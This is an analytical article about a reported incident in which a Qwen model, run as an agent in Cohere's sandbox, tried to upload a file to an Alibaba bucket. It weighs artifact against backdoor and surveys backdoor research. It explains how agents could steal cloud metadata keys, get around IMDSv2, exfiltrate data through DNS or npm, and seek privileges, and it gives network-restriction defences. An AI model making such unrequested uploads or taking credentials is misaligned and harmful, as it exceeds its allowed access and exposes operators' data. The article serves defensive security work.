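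*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some simple kinds of model can contain a backdoor that even a person with all the weights can't feasibly detect. The proof doesn't cover language models as developers normally train them, but it means that no practical method can detect backdoors in every kind of model.

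Researchers can do more once they have seen the behaviour they are looking for. The newsletter forumai reported an experiment on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which sometimes requests pages through an Alibaba file proxy that nobody has mentioned. The researchers located neurons, small computing units in the network, that were involved in this habit. Switching them off at the moment the model wrote the address stopped the requests. A lasting patch took three rounds, because the model kept writing the same request in other ways, for instance with "HTTP" in capital letters. This is encouraging for removing a known habit, but the researchers could begin only because the habit appeared often enough to study, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger gives them nothing to trace.

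Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, argues that the root problem is closed training data, without which nobody can conclusively determine that an open-weight model won't add backdoors to the code it writes. Access to the data would help a lot, since an investigator could search it for addresses and odd repeated phrases, but it might not settle the question, because 250 documents are easy to miss among billions.

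Even a clear dependence on a phrase wouldn't show that someone had planted it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports the security company Hirundo's finding that an earlier model, Qwen3-Coder, writes more or less secure code depending on which client the developer's instructions name. The model could have learned associations with those clients from ordinary text, even though the effect looks like a trigger. Hirundo also has an interest in the result because it publishes a modified version of the model, and no third party was known to have replicated the finding by 1 November.

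A test that found no backdoor in the official weights wouldn't rule one out in altered copies either. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and anyone who publishes one can add a backdoor.

### Weighing the three explanations

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. For a training artifact and a backdoor, the rule is

odds after the fact = odds before × P(fact | artifact) / P(fact | backdoor)

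If a fact is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however sinister the fact looks. The table shows a rough judgement of how well each explanation predicts the main facts.

| Fact | Training artifact | Test of the rule | Backdoor | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string without secrets | Likely | Likely | Less likely | Somewhat, against a backdoor |
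| Alibaba's own cloud as destination | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Yes, against a test |
| Many companies' hosts in prefilled runs | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Yes, against a backdoor |
| No known trigger | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| "NoSuchBucket" reply | Likely | Likely | Possible | Slightly, against a backdoor |
| Inspection of the machine before the upload | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |

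The string is what one would expect from a connection test, whether the model learned it in training or made it up for the task. Cohere itself calls the upload a "diagnostic file". A backdoor for stealing data should send data, though it could begin with a beacon, a small message that attackers use to learn that their software is running. But a beacon normally includes something that identifies the machine, and every copy of the model that sent this string would send the same 20 characters. The owner of the bucket would have to tell the machines apart by their internet addresses. The related proxy requests are also evidence against such a backdoor. In forumai's experiment, the model made these requests in 74 of 512 runs, and none of the 74 addresses contained any part of the page it was trying to read.

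The upload's destination does little to show whether the behavior was a training artifact or a planted backdoor, although news reports gave it the most attention. A model that practised on Alibaba's servers would probably write Alibaba addresses. Someone at Alibaba who wanted stolen data could easily use the same servers, but would have good reason to avoid them because the address would implicate the company. An outsider could also have rented a storage bucket there.

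The blog int8 measured how strongly models favour their maker's cloud by having several of them finish a `curl` command 100,000 times each. The Qwen model in the test was Qwen3.5-9B, which is older and smaller than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Qwen3.5-9B named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B did, a model from a Chinese laboratory without its own cloud business. But Qwen3.5-9B named OpenAI's servers about as often as Alibaba's, and presumably nobody planted OpenAI's address in a Qwen model. A model can therefore name a company's servers often without anyone having planned for it to send data there.

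The best evidence against a backdoor is that Check Point's replays of the recorded command led to 52 different destinations. Any trigger in the recorded text would have been present in every replay, so a backdoor meant to send data to `sanmaohe` should have produced that address nearly every time. Whoever planted it would gain nothing from uploads to dozens of hosts that belong to other people or don't exist.

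This evidence doesn't distinguish an artifact from a test of the rule, since the model would have had to make up an address in either case. It also doesn't rule out every backdoor, because someone might have trained the model to upload in certain circumstances but done it so badly that the model didn't learn the address.

The lack of a known trigger is weak evidence against a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor's trigger would normally stay undiscovered, especially when few people have looked. Cohere's re-run, which produced no upload attempt, is somewhat stronger evidence, because a reliable trigger in the prompt should have caused another attempt. If there is a backdoor, either its trigger was in something the model wrote during the first run, such as the conversation it invented, or the backdoor works only occasionally. Either would be a poor design for stealing from a chosen victim.

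Researchers do know of a condition that triggers the proxy requests. In forumai's experiment, the model made the 74 requests after the researchers returned a false 403 refusal when it tried to fetch a page. Refused requests are common on the web, so people would soon notice a backdoor that responded to them. A model would behave this way if it had learned in training to fetch pages through a proxy when a site refused them.

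Vals AI also found that the proxy addresses imitate signed links, which give temporary access to a stored file and usually include a date. The dates in the invented links fall in a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, and a model could easily have memorised links that were in use during its training. Someone planting a backdoor would have no reason to use links that were due to expire. The proxy requests are therefore very likely a training artifact. This is weaker evidence about the Beijing upload, which went to a different address with a different kind of command.

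As a rough estimate, a reader who starts with even odds between an artifact and a backdoor might judge the harmless string three times as likely under an artifact as under a backdoor, and the mixture of hosts ten times as likely. The odds would then be 30 to 1 in favour of an artifact, or 300 to 1 if the reader had started at 10 to 1. These factors are judgements, and a reader could defend smaller ones, but a backdoor would remain a serious possibility only if they were close to 1.

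*No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, although US officials cite backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Backdoors are hard to find, so this lowers the starting odds of a planted backdoor only a little.

### The missing bucket

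According to Franzen, the X user Mercuriusdream posted a screenshot of an Alibaba Cloud error for the bucket before VentureBeat made the request that returned "NoSuchBucket".

The storage service returns this error when the requested name isn't in its current list of buckets. The bucket may never have existed, or its owner may have deleted it, either before Cohere's test or when the report came out. Deleting an empty bucket takes seconds, and VentureBeat would have received the same error in all three cases.

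The error doesn't identify a former owner either. A bucket registered under that name now would be no better as evidence, because its owner may have nothing to do with the model.

The reply still counts slightly against a backdoor. Someone collecting data would have needed a working bucket, at least until the report appeared, and would have been foolish to leave the name free for a stranger to take. A missing bucket is more expected if the model made up the name or remembered a bucket from a finished training run. But a habit of inventing addresses may explain both the missing bucket and the mixture of hosts, so the two should not be treated as fully independent evidence.

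If Alibaba itself had planted a backdoor, it could have logged the sender without owning a bucket because, as Franzen notes, a request to a missing bucket can still reach the provider's infrastructure. It would not normally have stored the content.

### A sceptic who read the traces

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's report, one person who was at first sceptical of Cohere's report reviewed the released traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. The reviewer, whom the summary doesn't name, found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

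The first half of the verdict is somewhat credible because it went against the reviewer's initial opinion, and others have since confirmed it. The site sai.science ran the models in a sandbox and saw made-up addresses in five of twenty runs with Flash-Next and three of twenty with Qwen3.8-27B. A few of the addresses were on Alibaba's servers. The second half is weaker than it sounds, since a single trace and a script that completes text would probably not reveal a backdoor if there were one. The mixture of hosts is better evidence against a backdoor than the reviewer's failure to find one.

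Bot Mutiny reports that Cohere believes nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say whether the behaviour is an artifact or intended. Outsiders can't prove it either way, but they can say which is much more likely.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The rule-testing explanation is the easiest to check. If the model tends to test its rules, it should do so for other attacks too. For example, given the benchmark task about `at`, it should sometimes schedule something harmless before writing the rule. A few hundred tasks with different attacks would show how often the model's activity matches the attack in the task. If it kept making uploads unrelated to the attack, that would rule out this explanation.

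Alibaba has the best material for testing the other two explanations. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning could show whether the habit arose at that stage, but not whether someone planted it then. To test for planting, Alibaba would need checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. If the model learned the habit from practice tasks, upload commands should become gradually more likely during agent training, along with other commands from the same tasks. A small batch of planted examples would more likely cause a sudden jump between two checkpoints, without a similar change in related commands. Since uploads are so rare, Alibaba should compute how likely each checkpoint is to produce the recorded command instead of waiting for new attempts.

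Outsiders have begun testing sibling models. Vals AI searched the records of its evaluations and found the proxy requests from three Qwen3.8 models but no Qwen3.7 models. The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's prefilling under varied conditions and found the proxy's address in 253 of 31,000 completions by Qwen3.8-27B (about 0.8 per cent). Two Qwen3.6 models never produced it. So something changed with the 3.8 generation. New training environments would explain the change, but so would a backdoor added to the whole generation, so the results are mainly useful for deciding which training data to examine.

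None of this settles the question of the upload. In 170 attempts, sai.science saw no uploads, as expected at Cohere's rate of less than one in 100,000 calls. A useful next step would be to prefill the beginning of an upload command in each sibling model and compare the destinations. If a 3.7 model named Alibaba buckets just as often, the preference for them would predate whatever changed in 3.8.

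Anyone can search public code for `sanmaohe`. The search should cover only material from before 26 October 2026, because later pages will mostly be about the incident. If the name turned up in an old project by an unrelated developer, the model probably memorised it, and a backdoor would become very hard to believe. Finding nothing would mean much less, because the name could come from private code or the model could have invented it.

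Alibaba's ownership records would be the most informative evidence. They should show whether the bucket ever existed, which account owned it, when the owner created and deleted it, and whether it accepted uploads from strangers. If the bucket never existed, the model made up the name. If the Qwen team had used it for training, the artifact explanation would be almost certain. It would be suspicious if an unknown customer had opened the bucket to public uploads shortly before the model's release and deleted it on the day of Cohere's report.

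Alibaba has an interest in the answer, so an independent auditor would need to see the records. If the storage service also keeps logs of failed requests, the auditor could search them for the bucket's name and count how many other copies of the model tried to upload there.

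## What running a model on your own servers protects, and how to limit an agent's network access

An operator can prevent uploads like the one in Cohere's test without knowing whether a training habit or a backdoor caused it. Cornelißen argues that the intention hardly matters to anyone running the model, because an agent with a shell and a network connection should never be able to reach an unapproved upload destination. Moving the model onto the company's own servers doesn't block access to those destinations.

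### Where a confidential file can go

When a company uses a vendor's service to get a model's help with confidential source code, its software sends the code to the vendor's servers. Encryption protects the code in transit and in storage, but the prompt is unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes it, as Kerner explains. The company has to trust the vendor not to read or keep it. Cohere's Model Vault uses confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a running system's memory so that the machine's operators can't read it. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

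If the company runs the model itself and the model only answers in text, the file goes from an employee's computer to the company's server, and Alibaba receives nothing. The remaining leaks come from other software. The inference engine vLLM, for example, sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers by default, but not the prompts. Chat programs can leak more serious information, because many automatically load images linked in the model's reply, and those links can contain text from the conversation. Operators can turn off both the usage statistics and the automatic image loading.

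If the company runs the model as an agent, the harness still sends the file only to the company's own model server, but it also runs the model's commands on a machine that holds the file and can connect to the internet. A single `curl` command can send the file to any server that accepts it, even though the weights and the prompt stay on the company's machines.

Many coding agents combine a vendor's model with a harness on the developer's laptop, which leaves both routes open:

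| Set-up | Does the model's vendor receive the prompts? | Can the model's output send data elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's service, text only | Yes | Only if the chat program loads links |
| Self-hosted, text only | No | Only if the chat program loads links |
| Vendor's model, agent on the customer's machine | Yes | Yes, to any server the machine can reach |
| Self-hosted agent with a shell and a network | No | Yes, to any server the machine can reach |

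Self-hosting changes the middle column but not the last one. It still helps because one fewer company sees the data. The security blog Educated Guesswork also calls local models "somewhat safer" than hosted ones, but warns that they may behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them.

The last column doesn't depend on who trained the model, either. An unwanted upload can also start with a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a web page or file the agent reads, and an American model with a shell and an open network connection is exposed to that too.

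### How many organisations are exposed

Nobody has published a count of the organisations that run Qwen models as agents with an open network connection. Cohere and the press use broader figures, most of which are little help in estimating the size of this group.

Cohere writes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026. The number comes from a report that Hugging Face (2026) published that month, and the accompanying chart covers 2025. The median downloaded model in the report had 406 million parameters. Models that small mostly do jobs such as search and tagging documents, and few could work as agents. Hugging Face adds that automated systems inflate the download counts of small models. The 41 per cent is therefore good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but not that they are widely used as agents.

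The count of more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives also comes from Hugging Face, and including every model with a Qwen tag raises it above 200,000. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448 and was growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). None of the 113,000 can be based on Flash-Next, because Alibaba released that model five months after the count. Derivatives of older Qwen models may not behave the same way, since the Alibaba proxy requests seem to have begun with the 3.8 generation.

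The third figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Cohere says Chinese models handled more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which relays a CNBC report, says the share had been above 30 per cent every week since 8 February and peaked at 46 per cent. But CNBC's wording, which Human Progress reproduces, describes the share of tokens used by US companies, not of all traffic.

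Both shares have since risen. Chinese models handled 58 per cent of American firms' tokens by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, in the week to 22 November. Yicai Global notes that the data exclude models that companies run on their own premises. OpenRouter's figures therefore leave out the organisations that Cohere's warning is about.

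IntuitionLabs (2026) recorded 351,374 downloads of Flash-Next by 5 September, and Cornelißen found more than three million by 27 October, an average increase of about 51,000 a day. Three million complete copies at 360 gigabytes each would total more than a billion gigabytes. Most of the recorded downloads were probably much smaller, because Hugging Face normally counts a request for a model's small settings file as a download, and automated software can make such requests many times a day. Some people request these files but never run the model. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Qwen 4 - Preview) vs 3.8 27B*, a comparison posted on Hugging Face, relies on the settings files because its writer's graphics card had only 32 gigabytes of memory and could not run the model.

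The number of exposed organisations could range from hundreds to many thousands. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) names data privacy as one reason organisations adopt open-weight models, and says that many adopters are not addressing the risks. Organisations that chose Qwen to keep their data private may be the least likely to monitor outgoing network traffic.

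### What a cloud server gets from the metadata address

Cohere's follow-up tests, in which the model often completed commands with the metadata address 169.254.169.254, raised a second risk for agents on rented servers. A program on such a server often needs other services from the same provider, for example to read files from the company's storage. The company therefore assigns the server a role, which is a set of permissions, and the server fetches temporary keys for that role from the metadata address. This avoids keeping a permanent password on every server, which would be dangerous.

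On Amazon's older version of the service, getting a role's credentials takes two plain web requests. The first returns the role's name. The second adds that name to the address and returns an access key, its secret, a token and an expiry time, usually some hours ahead. The service doesn't require a password because the provider can tell which server sent the request. The provider can't distinguish between programs on that server, so an agent's shell command gets the same response as the software the role was meant for.

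The keys grant all the role's permissions. If the role can read a customer database, an agent with the keys can read it too. The harness also adds the keys to the model's context like any other result, and they may end up in log files. Unless the operator has restricted where the keys work, anyone who obtains a copy can use them from another computer until they expire. If the server has no role, the agent can't get these keys from it.

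Capital One, an American bank, lost data this way in 2019. An outsider got a misconfigured security program on one of the bank's Amazon servers to request the metadata address and return the keys, then used them to download records of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Amazon introduced a second version of the service later that year. With that version, a program has to send a PUT request to get a session token, then include the token in a header, a labelled line of extra information, with each further request. An outsider who can only make a server fetch an address can't send the PUT request or add the header.

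An agent with a shell can do both. The two commands are in Amazon's public documentation, so a model has probably seen them many times. If the operator has set the server to refuse the old version, session tokens stop the one-line request a model might write out of habit. They don't stop an agent that responds to the refusal by looking up the right procedure. Google and Microsoft require a fixed header instead of a session token, and an agent can easily add that header too.

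Amazon's new version has a second feature that is more useful here, which lets the operator limit how many network hops the reply containing the token can make. With a limit of one, the reply reaches programs on the server itself, but an agent in a container with its own virtual network never receives a token because the container is one hop further away. However, operators often raise the limit to two so that ordinary software in containers can fetch its keys, and the limit doesn't affect a container that shares the server's network.

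### The defences, from most to least effective

Only one of the common defences would have stopped the Beijing upload by itself. The others limit the damage from a worse command or help the operator notice it.

That defence is to block all outbound traffic and then allow only the destinations the task needs. Cohere's sandbox was the strictest case and allowed no destinations. The detection task required no network, so an operator could do the same with almost no disruption. A coding agent is harder to restrict because it may need packages, documentation and a code repository. Someone has to decide on each new request, and the agent's work stops until they do. Blocking only Alibaba's addresses, or all addresses in China, would be easier but much weaker, because no blocklist would have covered all the hosts that the model wrote in Check Point's replays.

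The next step is to block the metadata address. This would have stopped any attempt to fetch keys, though not the upload. It needs its own rule because the provider answers these requests inside its own infrastructure, so they never reach a firewall at the edge of the company's network. Amazon's standard firewall rules for a server, called security groups, don't filter them either. An operator can switch the metadata service off for a server that doesn't need it, or have the server refuse such requests from the agent's container. Any software in that container that relies on the role's keys will then stop working.

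Withholding real credentials also would not have stopped the upload, whose 20 characters contained no secret, but it would limit the loss if another command sent out the contents of a disk. Developers' machines tend to hold keys in several places, including environment variables, settings files in the home folder and old command histories, and an agent running under the developer's account can read them all. An agent is safer with its own account and a short-lived key that only lets it read one repository. Better still, a separate program outside the container can add the key to approved requests, so the agent never holds it. These restrictions take more work to set up, and a person or another system has to do the steps that need wider permissions, such as publishing the finished software.

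Restricting an agent's privileges inside the container protects the other defences, because an agent with administrator rights over the container's network could delete a blocking rule the operator had placed there. It would not have stopped the upload either, since an ordinary user can run `curl`. Cornelißen recommends switching off unprivileged user namespaces, the Linux feature involved when Flash-Next sought higher privileges. The feature gives ordinary users access to parts of the operating system's core that they can't normally reach. It doesn't make them administrators of the whole machine, but attackers have used faults in those parts to break out of containers. Some web browsers and container tools need the feature and may stop working or lose protections of their own without it. Operators who run untrusted agents can instead use a virtual machine, which has its own operating system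 core but starts more slowly and uses more memory.

Without a log of every command, including blocked ones, an operator would not know that an upload had been attempted, though logging does not prevent one. The harness's command log is not enough, because when an agent writes and runs a script, the harness records the script's name, but the script's network requests appear only in the log of the firewall or proxy (a server that makes web requests on behalf of other machines). The agent should not have access to either log. The main drawback is the time it takes to read them. Installers and development tools contact many servers for ordinary reasons, so blocked requests will be common, and at Cohere's rate stray uploads would be a tiny fraction of them. An alert for the first request to each new host would produce far fewer messages than an alert for every blocked request.

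Keeping test and production systems apart comes last because it limits only what goes wrong during testing. Cornelißen advises that an agent being evaluated with network access should not be able to read any real credentials. If Cohere had run its benchmark on a developer's ordinary laptop, the test could have exposed the company's data. A separate test system costs money and needs invented data realistic enough for the results to be useful.

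### A coding agent that needs one package repository

For example, an agent working on a Python program might have to install packages from PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The operator can put the agent in a container on an internal network with no route to the internet. The container can reach two other machines, one that runs the model and one that acts as a proxy.

The proxy's list of approved destinations needs two entries even though there is only one repository, because PyPI keeps its index at `pypi.org` and the packages themselves at `files.pythonhosted.org`. Operators who approve only the first find that searches work and downloads fail, and some then give up and open the whole network. With both entries in place, the agent's requests would have these results:

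| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Install a package | The proxy allows both hosts, and the installation succeeds |
| Upload a string to the Beijing bucket through the proxy | The proxy refuses and logs the bucket's full address |
| Make the same upload without the proxy | The request fails because there is no route |
| Fetch keys from the metadata address | The proxy refuses, and a direct request has no route |
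| List `/tmp`, look for `curl` or read the DNS settings | The commands succeed, since they need no network |

A proxy reliably restricts an agent only if the container has no other route to the internet. Operators usually configure programs to use a proxy through an environment variable, but a program can ignore it, and `curl` has an option for doing so. If the container also had a normal internet connection, the upload would bypass the proxy.

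An agent may also be able to send data out through DNS. To look up a name, a computer sends it to the company's DNS server, which may forward it to a server run by the domain's owner. The owner can read the whole name, so an agent could put data in it. A name can have up to 253 characters. If about 200 of them carry 5 bits each, one lookup conveys 125 bytes. A one-megabyte file would take 8,000 lookups, but a password fits in one. In 2024 Docker, the most widely used container software, fixed a fault that let containers on internal networks make outside lookups. In this set-up the proxy looks up the approved names itself, so the operator can block all outside lookups by the agent.

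In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) reports trying several ways to stop a local agent's outbound traffic and finding that two "looked fine and did nothing". The only way to know whether a block works is to test it from inside the container. An operator can try to upload a harmless string to a server the company owns, look up an outside domain name, and request the metadata address. All three attempts should fail, and the operator should repeat them after every change to the network or the container software.

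Even a working list can't guarantee that nothing gets out, because approved destinations can receive data too. PyPI accepts new packages at a separate address, `upload.pypi.org`, which the proxy would refuse. But npm, the main repository for JavaScript, accepts them at the same address that serves downloads. An agent with an npm account key, either left in the container or supplied in a prompt injection, could publish the company's code there as a package. Download requests can also leak data. If the agent requests a package with a password as its name, the repository replies that no such package exists, but its logs now contain the password. Few outsiders could read those logs, so this is a much smaller risk than an upload to a stranger's storage bucket.

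Cloud storage is the most dangerous kind of destination to approve. Approving every address that ends in the provider's domain lets the agent reach the buckets of all the provider's customers, and anyone can become a customer. Approving only the project's full bucket name is safer when that name is part of the host name. Some storage addresses put the bucket name after the host name, where encryption hides it from the proxy unless the proxy decrypts the traffic. Decryption requires installing the company's own certificate in the container. The proxy could then also allow downloads and block uploads, but it would handle every secret that passes through, and some programs don't work with such a proxy.

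For sensitive work, the company can keep its own copy of the packages it has approved and let the agent connect only to that copy. Then no package request leaves the company, as long as the copy doesn't fetch missing packages from the public repository on demand. The drawback is that someone has to add each new package and version by hand.

### A model compared with downloaded software

Ivan Zhang of Cohere advises organisations to treat an open model like any program downloaded from the internet. This is sound practical advice. Cautious companies already run unfamiliar programs with few permissions, keep them away from secrets and monitor their connections, and each of these habits would help with an agent. The advice also counters the assumption that software is safe because it runs locally, since a malicious email attachment runs locally too.

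A model's weights are harder to inspect than a program. An auditor with a program's source code can look for every place where it opens a connection. Without the source code, a specialist can still take the finished program apart, and a text search will often find a server address written into it. Flash-Next's weights contain no such text, so searching them for `sanmaohe` would find nothing even if the model had memorised the name. An auditor can also compile published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program. Nobody outside Alibaba could do the equivalent with Flash-Next, because it would mean repeating the training with the same data.

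Companies also verify downloads with a checksum, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that a copy of Flash-Next is identical to the one Alibaba published, but it doesn't show what the model will do.

Testing a model is also less reassuring than testing ordinary software. A program without networking code can't upload a file, whatever input it gets, but a model can write a command for any tool the harness offers. Models are also harder to repair. A software company can correct a faulty line of code and send the fix to its users, whereas Alibaba would have to retrain the model and persuade everyone who downloaded it to replace hundreds of gigabytes.

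A model is in one respect easier to control than a downloaded program, because it can act only through its harness, which the operator chooses and can inspect line by line. A downloaded program runs with all the permissions of the account that starts it and may have many ways to reach the network. Web browsers are a closer comparison. Every day they run code from thousands of unknown sites that no user has audited, and they limit the harm by denying that code access to the user's files and most of the machine. A harness with an unrestricted shell gives the model's commands far more freedom than a browser gives a web page.

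## What governments restrict, and Cohere's stake in the finding

An operator can limit an agent's network access no matter who trained the model. Government rules on Chinese AI mostly name a developer or a product, and often don't make clear whether an agency may download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. According to Bot Mutiny, Cohere used its post to call on governments to say whether their restrictions apply to models run this way.

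The uncertainty arises because an agency can use a Chinese model in several ways. Data goes to China if employees use the developer's app or the agency's software sends prompts to the developer's servers. The agency can also download the weights or buy a product with a Chinese model built in, and then the prompts may never leave the country. Officials have little reason to mention weights in a rule if they only want to keep data off Chinese servers, but they have to cover every copy, wherever it runs, if they worry about what a developer may have trained a model to do.

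### The US order to remove DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026, six days before Cohere's post, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order against DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. Federal civilian agencies have to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, gives the order's original date as 24 July. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began in July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order.

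Most of the reasons DHS gives concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, its app collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the state's intelligence services wide access to companies' systems. These reasons don't apply to model weights on an agency's server. But DHS adds that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A Safetensors file holds only numbers, so it can't contain malware in the ordinary sense, but a model's tendency to upload files could count as a vulnerability.

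The order very probably covers weights, although none of the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes mentions them. It extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", and a supplier can develop such a product by downloading the weights without ever contacting DeepSeek. It would be odd to forbid the supplier's product and allow the agency's own copy of the same model. The legal definition also supports this reading. A removal order requires agencies to take certain articles off their information systems, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and weights on an agency's server are on its information system whether or not the model connects to any outside server.

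The US government had largely answered Cohere's question about DeepSeek's models in civilian agencies before Cohere asked it. The order doesn't apply to Qwen, so an agency that deleted a DeepSeek model in July could have replaced it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a month later without breaching the order. Some models also combine both developers' work. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training Qwen models on DeepSeek's outputs. The order presumably forbids those models, even though Alibaba did most of the training, and allows the Qwen models they came from.

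The 2018 law behind the order also limits its scope. DHS can issue such orders only for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Under a 2020 rule on GovInfo, the US government's document site, these orders cover systems outside the government only where an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor.

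The part about third-party products will be the hardest to enforce, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls it a major tracking challenge. An agency can search its purchase records for DeepSeek's name, but a supplier may not have disclosed which model its product contains. Until agencies have completely removed DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks and add controls to stop data from leaving. Those measures would work equally well for Qwen.

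### South Korea, Virginia and a Senate bill

South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and possible leaks, Yonhap reports. Those concerns are about the online service. If a ministry enforces the restriction by blocking DeepSeek's website, an employee can still run a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere.

According to LexBlog's summary, Virginia's executive order bars state employees and contractors from "downloading or using DeepSeek's AI" on state equipment. It also bars anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. The wording covers downloading the model's weights, since they are DeepSeek's AI, though whoever drafted it may have been thinking of a phone app.

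A US Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and "any successor application or service" from DeepSeek's owner, the investment firm High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That wording doesn't cover an agency that loads the weights into vLLM, because the agency is using neither DeepSeek's application nor its service.

The last two columns of this table are readings of the wording, and a court or an agency's lawyers could differ:

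| Rule | What it names | DeepSeek weights on a government server | Qwen weights on the same server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on them | Very probably restricted | Allowed |
| South Korea | DeepSeek on government computers | Unclear | Allowed |
| Virginia | Downloading or using DeepSeek's AI | Restricted | Allowed |
| Senate bill | DeepSeek's application or service | Probably allowed | Allowed |

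LexBlog also describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. Such a ban could cover Qwen.

### The House chairs' report

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want a similar rule for the federal government. On 20 November 2026, they published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

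Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies that the investigation examined. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

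Anysphere's case shows why agencies will struggle to enforce the DHS order. An agency could buy an American coding agent with a Chinese model inside and have no way of knowing. Two of the chairs' twelve recommendations address this problem. One is a standard for recording where a model comes from, and the other is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They want the government to support American open-weight models and to evaluate Chinese ones systematically.

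A ban could take time to carry out. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost at once, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take six months. The DHS order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek "immediately" or seek an exception.

The committees say that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company hosts the model on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This view is closer to the belief that Cohere criticised than the committees' warnings suggest. They are right about a model that only summarises support calls, but hosting it in the United States does less to contain an agent that can run shell commands.

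Cohere's test would have been an obvious example for the chairs' fifth finding, that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Bot Mutiny lists other evidence for the finding, including research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) mentions Cohere, though the chairs could have cited its test without either account reporting it. The test can't have prompted the investigation, which began in April. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), already named Alibaba among the developers.

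The chairs' foreword also describes attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Keeping Chinese models out of American agencies would not prevent such attacks, since attackers can download the weights too.

*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible if restrictions follow, because the chairs themselves say companies choose these models partly for their price.

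### What Cohere stands to gain

Cohere would profit from the clarification it asked for. If a government said that its restrictions cover downloaded Chinese weights, its agencies would need another model they could run under their own control, which is what Cohere sells. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch made the same point.

The post is partly marketing. In it, Cohere promotes its own models as sovereign and auditable and addresses the worries of "security chiefs and policymakers" in Ottawa, Washington, London, Berlin and Tokyo. The test came from Cohere Cyber, which Cohere had just set up as part of its planned purchase of AISLE, and a striking finding about a popular model is good publicity for a new security business.

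Cohere also published quickly. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the test took place on the Friday before the Monday post. If so, Cohere investigated, wrote and published within about three days. No data had left the sandbox and the event was rare, so operators could have waited another week for the warning, and Cohere could have used that week to make the missing comparison with other models.

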